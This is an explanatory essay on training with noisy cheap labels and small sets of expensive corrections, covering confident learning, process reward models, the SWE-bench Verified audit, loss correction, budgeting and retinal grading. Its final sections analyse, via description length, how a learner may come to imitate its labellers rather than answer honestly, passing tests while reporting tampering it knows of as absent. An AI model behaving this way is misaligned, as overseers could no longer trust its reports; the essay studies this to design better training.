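The simplest sign of a wrong label is a model's uncertainty, but it would miss the screen clips, because a model that has learnt the viewer's pattern is confident about them. Another sign is a conflict between the model's prediction and the label. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding such conflicts. The method splits the data into parts and gets predictions for each part from a model trained on the others, so no model predicts the label of an example it was trained on. It then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with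 it. It marks an example as a likely error if the probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. Separate thresholds keep the method from assigning too many examples to a class the model is overconfident about. The method found several label errors in MNIST. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles have the broader label "projectile".

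This works well for lapses of attention. Suppose the model gives "no" an average probability of 90% on clips that the viewer labelled "no". If he carelessly answers "yes" to a clip of a plainly empty room, the model might give "no" a probability of 95%, which is above the 90% threshold, so the method marks the clip. On a screen clip, though, the model has learnt from thousands of others that a screen means "yes". It might give "no" a probability of 2%, and the method would miss the error. Northcutt and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the true class and not on the input, but errors like these depend on the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors this method identified did not match well with the errors people recognised.

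### Convincing wrong answers

A model's confident mistakes are easier to find when a separate check shows that it must be wrong. In mathematics, a program can compare a solution's final answer with the answer key, although it can't identify which step went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used this check to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. In the expensive process, people marked the steps one by one. To avoid wasting their time on obvious errors, the researchers mostly showed them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The current reward model rated these highly although the final answer was wrong, so it had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

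They repeated the selection over ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds. The finished dataset contains about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions. Comparing selection methods with human labellers would have cost too much, so the researchers trained smaller reward models on labels from their largest one instead. In this simulation, selecting mostly convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. The advantage seemed to shrink for the largest dataset, which used a fifth of the available solutions. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the model that did the selecting, training became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the results did not improve.

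The selection also skewed the data. The share of solutions that reached the correct answer fell from 85% in the first phase of collection to 13% after Lightman and colleagues introduced the selection. They judged the resulting data too unbalanced for training a model that grades whole solutions. The method also rarely selects solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the reward model can keep rating such reasoning highly.

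Since then, much of the research on process reward models has tried to replace human labellers. A common cheap method has a model complete a partial solution many times and judges the latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found these labels noisy, partly because a model can recover from a wrong step and still get the answer right. It therefore had a language model judge the same solutions and kept only those where both methods located the error at the same step. Only about 40% of 860,000 solutions passed, but a reward model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The filter avoids the cost of an audit, but it discards the solutions on which the two methods disagree, where an audit would probably reveal most.

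It also keeps the errors that both methods share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges on the same examples. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, ten such judges reduce variance about as much as three and a half independent ones.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, also select solutions for an expensive labeller, but their labeller is a large reasoning model, and they select the solutions their reward model is uncertain about. The reward model makes several estimates for each step. A solution goes to the labeller if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average estimate is not confident enough or the estimates differ too much. This halved the number of labels needed for the same performance. But the method skips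 solutions that the reward model is confidently wrong about, and Lightman and colleagues used the answer key to find those.

Proofs have no final answer to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that uses extra computation to verify difficult proofs, then uses the resulting labels to improve its verifier without human annotation. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses symbolic verification to construct faulty solutions whose first error is at a known position. It notes that models still have difficulty locating the first error in general.

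### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Selecting likely errors for review is also useful for test sets, where a wrong label can make a good model look bad. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a reported fault in real software. Automated tests, the cheap process here, decide whether it succeeds. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked every issue they raised.

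The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation, for instance a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for, and another 5.1% had other faults. An earlier review had missed these flaws, although three experts examined each of its 1,699 candidate problems to remove faults of this kind.

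The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because o3, one of its own models, had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are much more common among such problems than in the whole set, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes even a capable model fail. Similarly, the viewer mislabelled 63% of the clips that the difference classifier flagged but only 2% of the whole collection.

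If q is the share of flawed problems among the other 362, the share in the whole set is

0.276 × 0.594 + 0.724 × q = 0.164 + 0.724q.

The result is at least 16.4%, which is higher than the earlier estimate of 5 to 10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research institute's page about the benchmark, although the two figures may not cover the same faults. The audit provides no estimate of q. o3 solved the other problems consistently, so few of their tests are likely to reject every correct solution. But a model can pass an unfair test if it saw the original fix during training, and OpenAI found signs of this in every model it examined. An audit of failures would also miss tests that accept wrong solutions. The engineers could estimate q by reviewing a random sample of the 362. If they reviewed 60 and found no flaws, they could be 95% confident that q is below about 5%, which would put the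 share for the whole set between 16.4% and about 20%.

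## Adding corrections to the training data and dividing the budget

After an audit, the developers have two sets of labels that disagree in places, and they have to train one model on them. The obvious fix is to replace the cheap label wherever the panel gave a different answer. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the errors the audit found.

### Replacing and weighting labels

Overwriting works fairly well after the check of 3,000 flagged clips. The panel has corrected 1,900 of the 2,000 screen clips, so 95% of them are now labelled "no", and a learner will mostly predict "no" when it detects a screen. Overwriting has almost no effect after the random audit of 1,000 clips, because only 20 screen clips change to "no" and the other 1,980 are still labelled "yes". A learner that treats all screen clips alike gives "no" a probability of 1%. A more flexible learner might memorise the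 20 corrected clips and still answer "yes" to every new one. Overwriting therefore works only if the panel is right and the audit has covered most of the errors of each kind.

Developers can make a few corrections count for more by giving them a larger weight in training. If each panel label counts w times, the learner's probability of "no" on screen clips becomes

20w / (20w + 1,980),

which passes one half once w exceeds 99. With weights this large, a single careless mistake by the panel would also count 99 times.

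A natural choice is the weight 1/P from Chen's scoring rule, where P is the probability that the developers audit an input. In the random audit P is 1% and the weight is 100, so the 20 screen clips stand for all 2,000. But the 1,980 uncorrected labels are still in the data, and the learner's probability of "no" comes to just over 50%. The developers could discard the cheap labels and train on the weighted panel labels alone. Or they could follow the rest of Chen's rule and subtract each audited clip's cheap label with the same weight. The labels on the screen clips then add up to

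2,000 "yes" + 100 × (20 "no" − 20 "yes") = 2,000 "no".

The total is correct, but the subtraction gives some labels a negative weight. A neural network can lower the weighted loss on such a label without limit by giving the label less and less probability. The method described below, from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018), therefore allows only weights of zero or more.

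Weights matter most when the audit was not random. Suppose the panel checks all 3,000 flagged clips and a random 970 of the other 97,000. It will find about 1,901 errors in 3,970 clips, so if a learner is trained on those clips without weights, the viewer will be wrong in 48% of its training data. Giving the flagged clips a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 100 brings the total back to 2,000 errors in 100,000 clips, but it also makes the result noisier. The panel has a 37% chance of finding none of the 100 errors that the difference classifier missed, and if it finds only one, that clip will represent all 100.

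### Cheap labels first, expensive labels second

To keep the uncorrected labels from counteracting the corrections, the developers can train the model on all the cheap labels first, then continue training it on only the panel's labels. When the second stage begins, the model already gets 980 of the 1,000 audited clips right, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the 20 screen clips.

This approach assumes that the second set resembles the data the model will be used on. If the set held only flagged clips, where most of the answers are "no", the model might start to predict "no" too often on all clips. The second stage also has to be long enough to change the model's predictions about screens, but not so long that the model memorises 20 particular clips.

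Ren and colleagues tested further training on correct labels as a baseline for their own method. They changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a single class, to imitate annotators who overlook an object and label the picture "background". A network trained on these labels was 59.5% accurate. Further training on 100 correctly labelled images raised that to 82.8%, although a network trained on the 100 images alone reached only 15.9%. The 100 images were therefore enough to undo most of a mistake the network had already learnt, though too few to learn the task from. This mistake was easy to undo because it was the same for every kind of image.

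### Correcting the loss

Loss correction leaves the cheap labels as they are and changes how training compares the model's output with them. The model estimates the true answer, a table of error rates converts that estimate into a prediction of the cheap label, and training compares this prediction with the actual cheap label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) developed corrections of this kind for deep networks on the assumption that developers know the table. It also describes a "backward" version that multiplies the loss by the table's inverse.

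Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate the table from a small set of trusted labels, and call the result gold loss correction. The developers

1. train a first model to predict the cheap labels;
2. run it on the trusted examples of each true class and average its predicted probabilities, which gives that class's row of the table;
3. train a second model, passing its output through the table on cheaply labelled examples and comparing it directly with the label on trusted ones.

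For the clips, the audit of 1,000 gives this table:

| True answer, according to the panel | Viewer says "yes" | Viewer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes (930 clips) | 100% | 0% |
| no (70 clips) | 28.6% | 71.4% |

If the second model assigns probability q to "no", it predicts that the viewer will say "no" with probability 0.714q and "yes" with probability 1 − 0.714q.

Suppose first that the viewer's mistakes were lapses of attention, with a 28.6% chance of missing any removal. He would then say "no" for 71.4% of similar clips of an empty room. If q is the corrected model's probability that the object has gone, the best fit is 0.714q = 0.714, so q = 1. Without the correction, the model would settle at 71.4%. The correction would matter more if he missed 60% of removals, because it would change the model's answer from "yes" to "no".

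His real mistakes are all on screen clips, and he says "yes" to every one of those. The loss on each is

−ln(1 − 0.714q),

which is 0 when q = 0 and 1.25 when q = 1. Training pushes q to zero, and the model says that the object is present, exactly as it would have done without the correction. Adding the panel's 20 labels hardly helps. The combined loss on the screen clips is lowest at q = 1.4%, compared with 1% for simple replacement.

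The rates in the table are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that the assumption behind their estimate holds when each input has only one right answer, as each clip does. The third step goes wrong because it applies the average rate of 28.6% to every clip, although the viewer misses every removal behind a screen and none of the others. Like confident learning, the method assumes that errors depend only on the true answer.

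Developers who knew about the screen could draw up a separate table for screen clips. With the screen up, the viewer says "yes" whatever has happened, so the prediction of his answer is the same for every q. His labels therefore don't affect q for those clips, and the panel's 20 labels push it to 1. But the developers would have to know already that the screen matters, which is what the audit and the difference classifier are meant to discover.

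Gold loss correction does very well in experiments that satisfy its assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 labels from one class to another at rates from 0 to 100% and averaged the error across those rates. With 5% of the labels trusted, the average error was 6.6% with the correction, 53.3% without it and 39.6% for a network trained on the trusted labels alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried labels from a weak network, which were 40% accurate and whose mistakes depend on the picture. The correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the data trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted. They suggest that uncorrected training did so well because the weak labels had little bias. The labels were random draws from the weak network's probabilities, which would have scattered many of the errors, so this is a much easier test than the screen clips.

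Gold loss correction reached 80.7% accuracy on a million photographs of clothing whose labels came from online shops and contained real errors. An older correction that estimates its table without trusted labels reached 79.0%. In a related experiment on the same photographs, showing the network the trusted images more often, a form of weighting, also helped.

### Learning a weight for each example

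Ren and colleagues set the weights during training. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of ordinary examples and computes how slightly increasing each one's weight would change the model's loss on a trusted set. Examples that would reduce this loss receive a positive weight, and all others receive zero. The algorithm then updates the model using those weights. For a simple network, an example's weight depends on how similar it is to the trusted examples, both in its input and in the change it would make to the model. An example whose input resembles a trusted one but that would change the model in the opposite direction loses its influence.

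A screen clip labelled "yes" is such an example if the trusted set contains screen clips labelled "no". Unlike gold loss correction, this method can give different weights to two clips with the same true answer, so it could in principle deal with the viewer's errors. It assumes that the trusted set is clean and representative. It also removes bad labels without replacing them, so the model can learn about screens only from the 20 clips that the panel corrected.

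In the published tests, simpler methods did nearly as well as learned weights. When Ren and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-10 images a random wrong label, learned weights raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%, but random weights reached 86.1%. On the "background" errors, learned weights reached 86.7% and random weights only 69.5%, but a network that stopped its first stage of training early and then continued on the clean images reached 85.2%. Training with learned weights takes about three times as long as ordinary training. The advantage of learned weights was greatest with very few trusted labels. Using more than 100 clean images did not improve their results, and two-stage training caught up at about 1,000.

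Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and found an average error of 6.9% for gold loss correction and 27.3% for learned weights. The label errors depended only on the true class, which suits loss correction. Neither group tested an error pattern like the screen's, where the label is always wrong in one recognisable situation and always right elsewhere.

Some newer methods don't need trusted labels. *REALM* (2026) learns an expertise value for each annotator while it fine-tunes a language model, and gives less influence to those who seem unreliable. This helps when some annotators are generally worse than others. It would probably not help with the viewer. He is right 98% of the time, so he would get a high value, which would also apply to his screen clips.

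### Three budget regimes

All these methods assume that both sets of labels already exist. Developers who have not yet spent their money must also decide how many labels of each kind to buy. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this choice for language models that have already learned much of what a task requires and need labels mainly to elicit it.

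The experiments used standard language-understanding tasks, such as picking the sensible continuation of a passage or answering questions about science and social situations, rewritten as yes-or-no questions. The cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model first trained on 8,000 correct answers per task. The expensive labels were the benchmarks' own answers. The learner, Llama-3 8B, was about sixteen times larger and trained on the cheap labels first, then on a separate set of expensive ones. An expensive label notionally cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10, and the labels used to decide when to stop training counted towards the budget.

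The best division of the money fell into three regimes:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only cheap labels. There was not enough money to finish training on either kind, and ten rough labels taught the model more than one correct label.
- From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture did best. The developers could afford enough cheap labels for the model to learn all it could from them, after which a dollar was better spent on correct ones.
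- From $1,024, it was best to buy only expensive labels, because there was enough money to train on those alone.

Mallen and Belrose then compared several training methods on three of the tasks. The table shows accuracy at the best mixture for each budget. The last column gives the proportion of cheap labels that worked best for plain two-stage training.

| Budget | Cheap labels, then expensive | Same, with two solved examples in the prompt | Same, with uncertainty sampling | Cheap share of labels |
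|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 79% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 0% |

The 90% at $257 and the 30% at $1,025 are shares of labels, not of money. At these prices, $257 buys roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 expensive ones, so each kind takes about half the budget. At $1,025, the cheap labels take only about 4% of the spending.

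Uncertainty sampling means buying expensive labels for the examples on which the model is closest to 50–50 after the first stage. It gave 79% against 77% at $257 and no gain at the other budgets in the table. It could not have helped at $17 and $65, because the best plan at those budgets included no expensive labels. The gain at $257 is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The developers also have to pause between the stages while someone labels the selected examples. Putting two solved examples in the prompt was cheaper and added up to five points, and it mattered little whether their answers were correct.

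Larger models seem to need fewer expensive labels. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 correct answers did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this result weak evidence, because OpenAI may already have trained the model on similar questions and its service may include other optimisations.

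The experiments measure average accuracy and don't separate random from systematic errors in the cheap labels. An error like the viewer's, which affects 2% of inputs, could change the average by at most two percentage points and would be hard to see in these results. The expensive labels were also correct by definition, whereas a real panel would share some errors with the cheap process. Mallen and Belrose did not study tasks where a model must be more than 99% reliable. They say good labels might matter more for such tasks, because they would settle unusual cases, or less, if the model already has a clear idea of the task.

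The regimes suggest that the developers could instead spend the whole budget on panel labels and not use the viewer. The initial audit, the cheap labels and the check of flagged clips together cost as much as 300,000 cheap labels. The same money would pay the panel to label 6,000 random clips, including about 120 with a screen. That might be enough for a model that already understood video well, but not for one that needed 100,000 examples.

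### People, models or both

The ten-to-one price ratio in these experiments is modest by current standards. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates that a human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00 and one from a language model $0.001 to $0.01, a ratio of between 50 and 1,000. It reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in an hour on a graphics processor rented for $1.75, so labels cost far more than training.

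Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and machine-generated preference data at equal cost instead of at equal numbers of examples. As little as $200 to $400 of machine-generated comparisons produced a model with a high win rate, meaning that a judge usually preferred its replies. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not catch up on summarisation at any budget they tried. One widely used source of human preferences was also much worse than another, and a gap remained after they removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter. A labelling process that costs more is therefore not necessarily fit to correct a cheaper one. However, win rates depend on the judge, and a judge with the same systematic errors as the labels would favour a model that had learned them.

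Other work studies which labels to buy. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) select more examples from the tasks on which a model is less confident. Their method matched or beat the best existing methods on two datasets and cut annotation costs by up to 80%. Mallen and Belrose found little benefit from using confidence to choose examples within a single task, so confidence may be more useful for choosing between tasks. In *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that uses a confidence test to decide when to buy a label. They prove that its total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of labels it may buy, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a linear relationship that a fine-tuned language model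 may not follow.

A router sends each item to the labeller best suited to it, which is much the same job as a difference classifier does. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one for product data in online retail. It estimates whether a language model can label an item immediately, needs to reason at length first, or would be unreliable either way, in which case the item goes to a person. The paper treats the human answer as the truth but acknowledges that people can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules. Developers could route preference comparisons in the same way, for example by sending a comparison to careful reviewers whenever the prompt contains the user's own opinion, because labels tend to reward flattery in those cases.

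*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has both people and language models label preference comparisons, and uses trusted labels to improve the cheap process itself. The language models receive nearly the same written guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled comparisons retrieved from a gold-standard set. The equivalent for the clips would be to show the viewer several clips, with the panel's judgments, before he answers. If the retrieved clips also had a screen, he would learn that a screen can hide a removal, and one correction could prevent many errors. If they were similar in some other way, he would go on making the same mistake.

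### Grading eye scans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, the most severe. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a grading model on about 1.67 million photographs labelled by a screening network's graders or by individual ophthalmologists. For another 3,737 photographs, 0.22% as many, three retina specialists graded each image separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

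The ordinary grades contained systematic errors. In a separate test set, Krause and colleagues compared the majority grade of three ophthalmologists with the specialists' consensus and examined the 193 disagreements. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 20% involved image artefacts. Dust or a flaw on a lens can leave the same mark on many photographs, so graders may misread them all in the same way.

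The team trained the model only on the ordinary grades and treated the two main sources as separate prediction targets, so that a single prediction did not have to match both. They used the specialists' grades to choose the model's design and settings, including its image resolution, and to set the thresholds for each diagnosis. This takes far fewer expensive labels than training on them would, because the developers are choosing among a limited number of designs rather than teaching the task from scratch.

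Better labels made it easier to see which design was better. Higher image resolution seemed to improve detection of at least mild disease by less than 1% when the team measured it against the specialists' majority verdict before discussion. When they measured it against the consensus reached after discussion, the area under the curve rose from 0.952 to 0.984. This area is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A microaneurysm might fill a single pixel or less at the original resolution and about seven at the higher one, so a reference standard that missed microaneurysms would tend to hide the benefit of higher resolution.

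For moderate or worse disease, the area under the curve rose from 0.942 in Google's earlier model to 0.986 in the new one. Krause and colleagues credit the small consensus set with a substantial improvement, but they also changed the resolution, the network's architecture and the amount of ordinary training data. The change in resolution alone raised the area to 0.960. There was no version tuned on ordinary grades for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the specialists. Krause and colleagues left training on the consensus grades to future work.

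A later study in Thailand shows why audits of selected cases need weights. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared a Google model with the graders of the national screening programme on 25,326 images. Specialists reviewed the images on which the model and the graders disagreed about serious disease, and the main analysis accepted the shared answer on the rest. By that standard, the model detected 96.8% of moderate or worse cases and the graders 73.4%. The specialists then checked a random 5% of the agreements and upheld 96.2% of them. When the researchers applied this rate to all the agreements, detection fell to 86.2% for the model and 61.1% for the graders. Because healthy eyes far outnumber diseased ones, a small error rate among the agreements hid a large share of the diseased eyes.

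Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) that its developers still audit it about once a quarter. They draw roughly 400 images at random from everywhere the system is in use and have three ophthalmologists agree on a grade for each. Across 4,537 images from the Indian sites, the system identified 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases and correctly ruled out 96.4% of the rest. It graded the few it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral. These figures exclude images on which the ophthalmologists could not agree. Brant and colleagues trace the system to an earlier collection of about 130,000 images, so the results also don't test the small consensus set.

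## What a learner infers from corrected labels

Once the panel has corrected the screen clips, the new labels fit both the intended model and a model that imitates the panel. They also fit a model that still predicts the viewer but outputs "no" whenever a screen goes up. Which one a learner selects depends on how it chooses among models that fit the data. Researchers commonly assume that it favours models with short descriptions, which lets them work out how many corrections would be needed, and of what kind.

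### The scoring rule

According to the minimum description length principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that lets a sender transmit the labels in the fewest bits. The receiver already has the inputs. The sender first transmits the model, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total as

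L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the description length of model p in bits and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y for input x. A label that the model predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing. A label to which it gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one to which it gave a probability of about one in a thousand adds 10.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ models can have a description of k bits or fewer, so short descriptions are scarce. Suppose a learner starts by giving each model a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the model's description in bits, and then updates on the labels. It will rank the models exactly as ranking them by total bits would, and a model whose total is 10 bits shorter than another's will be about a thousand times as probable.

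Christiano's 2021 proposal gives illustrative lengths for the candidates. They all share a model of the world, which might take a trillion bits and cancels out of the comparison. Beyond that, the cheap imitator takes 1,000 bits, the expensive imitator 2,000 and the intended model 10,000. Nobody has measured these lengths. The argument depends on their order and the gaps between them.

### Why honest answers might take more bits

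A model that predicts events in a world with people in it already has to predict what people will say, so to imitate the viewer it only needs to find that prediction and output it. Answering honestly requires it to translate its own representation into language. For example, if it represents the room as thousands of surfaces and light sources, it needs a rule for which surfaces make up "the object" and which positions count as "in the room".

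*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that the intended, honest model can be longer than the imitator, even if the imitator has to build its model of people from scratch. The honest model needs only a definition for each concept, but these definitions get longer the more the model's concepts differ from people's. The imitator's length depends only on the people, although it must contain everything they believe about how the world works.

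Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by three fixed rules. The people in the example see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. To answer honestly about an object, a model that tracks cells needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. To imitate the people, the model needs only their rules for how objects behave, and the description of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, imitation needs a shorter description than honest answering does. Christiano and colleagues want training methods that work in the worst case, so they only need to show that this could happen. They don't estimate how often it would.

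### How far corrections go

Suppose first that the training set contains only the 98,000 clips without a screen. All three models fit those labels, so each model's total is just its length. The cheap imitator has the lowest total, 9,000 bits less than the intended model's.

The developers add screen clips with the panel's label, "no". The cheap imitator predicts with near certainty that the viewer would say "yes", so each correction adds 10 bits to its total. After 100 corrections its total is 2,000 bits, equal to the expensive imitator's. After 900 it is 10,000 bits, equal to the intended model's. With more than 900 corrections, the intended model has a lower total than the cheap imitator.

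The model that imitates the panel still beats the intended model. It fits every correction, because the panel supplied them, and its description is 8,000 bits shorter. Under a plain preference for short descriptions, the intended model never ranks first, however many corrections there are. Giving the corrections more weight doesn't help either. Counting each one 100 times raises the penalty on the model that imitates the cheap labelling process from 10 bits per correction to 1,000, but the other two models still have no penalty.

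Replacing the panel with a better labeller has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine a security camera with a hundred software weaknesses. An operator secretly exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only a few others wrongly reports that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a model that predicts this observer's answers does badly. A model that predicts the answers of an observer who checks all one hundred weaknesses does well, but it is still imitating an observer. If AI assistants teach people to recognise more kinds of tampering, a model can predict what those people would answer. Such a model fails only when the tampering relies on something that neither the people nor their assistants understand, and then nobody can supply a correct label for training. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough and that the training method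 must favour honest answers for some other reason.

One possible way to favour an honest model over one that imitates human judgement is to penalise computation time instead of description length. For every question, an imitator has to compute what a person would infer from the evidence, while an honest model may be able to reuse something it has already computed. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising than penalising length, but not reliable. If the person's inferences are easy to reproduce and the model's own representation is enormous, imitation could take less time as well as have a shorter description.

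### The learned exception

A model that takes fewer bits than the imitator could predict the viewer but add the rule "say no when the view is blocked". It would fit every corrected screen clip. The rule might be short, because the shared world model already represents screens. If the rule takes 300 bits, the total is 1,300.

| Corrected screen clips | Cheap imitator | Cheap imitator with exception | Expensive imitator | Intended model |
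|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 900 | 10,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,900 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

With the 20 corrections from the random audit, the plain cheap imitator has the lowest total, even if the developers discard the 1,980 screen clips that nobody corrected. After 30 corrections, the exception reduces the total by at least as much as it adds, and further screen clips make no difference.

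A model that has learnt the exception passes any test made of similar clips, but it hasn't learnt to report where the object is. It outputs "no" when somebody puts up a screen but leaves the object alone, and "yes" when a thief swaps the object for a replica in full view and the viewer doesn't notice. The developers can stage clips of the first kind cheaply, and each one would add about 10 bits to the loss of the model with the exception.

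Corrections of other kinds also raise its total. Suppose each kind of error needs its own exception at 300 bits. For each kind the learner can either add the exception or accept a loss of 10 bits per correction, whichever is cheaper. The best cheap imitator then has a total of

1,000 + Σ min(300, 10nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of corrections of kind i. The effect of 900 corrections therefore depends on how the developers spread them:

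- If all 900 show screens, the total is 1,300 and the exception wins.
- If they cover four kinds of error equally, the total is 2,200 and the expensive imitator wins.
- If they cover 30 kinds equally, the total is 10,000, level with the intended model but still far behind the expensive imitator.

Corrections that fit one easily described pattern mostly teach the learner an exception for that pattern, while varied corrections require exceptions that take longer to describe. Two errors count as different kinds only if no short rule covers both. Screens, smoke and a closed door all block the view, so one exception may cover all three. A replica or a looped recording needs another. A general rule such as "say what someone would say after checking the other cameras and the logs" covers everything the panel can detect, but a learner that follows it is imitating the expensive labelling process instead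 of the cheap one. In Christiano's figures, that rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, which is why variety alone can't take the learner past imitating the expensive process.

The argument about exceptions is an inference from the scoring rule, not a published result, and the 300-bit figure is invented. Christiano and colleagues mention only arbitrary exceptions, such as a model that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana". They set these aside, expecting ordinary training to avoid them. An arbitrary exception makes the model longer without improving its fit, whereas an exception for screens improves the fit with every correction.

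### Errors left uncorrected

Every predictable error that stays in the labels has the opposite effect, because it adds about 10 bits to the intended model's total and nothing to the total of a model that predicts the error. If the intended model starts with a lead of A bits, A/10 such errors erase it. Random lapses don't reduce the lead in this way, because no candidate can predict them and they raise every total by about the same amount.

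The check of 3,000 flagged clips left 100 errors, perhaps all in dark rooms. Encoding those 100 labels as exceptions adds 1,000 bits to the intended model's total, raising it to 11,000. The expensive imitator rises to 3,000 and the cheap imitator with the screen exception to 2,300, because both also answer "no" on these clips, which are labelled "yes". If another 100 bits narrow the screen exception to "say no when the view is blocked and the room is lit", the cheap imitator fits every label with a total of 1,400 bits. It then reproduces the whole labelling procedure, including the errors the audit left in dark rooms.

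The intended model's lead is a fixed number of bits, but the number of errors grows with the dataset, so at a constant error rate a large enough dataset will cancel any lead. To preserve a lead of 1,000 bits, the developers must keep predictable errors below 0.1% of 100,000 labels, or below 0.001% of ten million. Christiano and colleagues call the tolerable amount of error a "margin of error" and note that it widens if the model can learn from less data. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn honest answers, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough. But some ways of learning from less data may also favour imitation, for example by letting the part of the model that answers questions reuse the part that predicts people.

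Longer answers create a further problem, because a question can usually be answered correctly in many different ways, and an imitator can predict which wording the labeller would choose. If that saves the imitator a tenth of a bit per answer, 10,000 correct answers cancel a 1,000-bit lead over it. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of answers instead and penalising an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, so that a correct answer isn't penalised for unusual wording.

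With the figures used here, the intended model has the lowest total only if all of these conditions hold:

- The corrections cost the plain cheap imitator more than 9,000 bits, which takes more than 900 of them.
- No set of exceptions accounts for the corrections at a cost of less than 9,000 bits.
- Something removes the expensive imitator's lead of 8,000 bits. This could be a different preference in the learner, such as the one that training a model to give two answers at once is meant to create, or more than 800 correctly labelled cases that the panel would get wrong.
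- The remaining predictable errors number fewer than A/10, where A is the lead that the intended model would have without them.

### Do trained networks prefer short descriptions?

Researchers disagree about whether imitation has an advantage. Christiano wrote in 2021 that many of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected to find a way to get capable models to answer honestly on questions beyond their training data, while many alignment researchers doubted it. Part of the disagreement is about whether description length has much to do with how neural networks learn.

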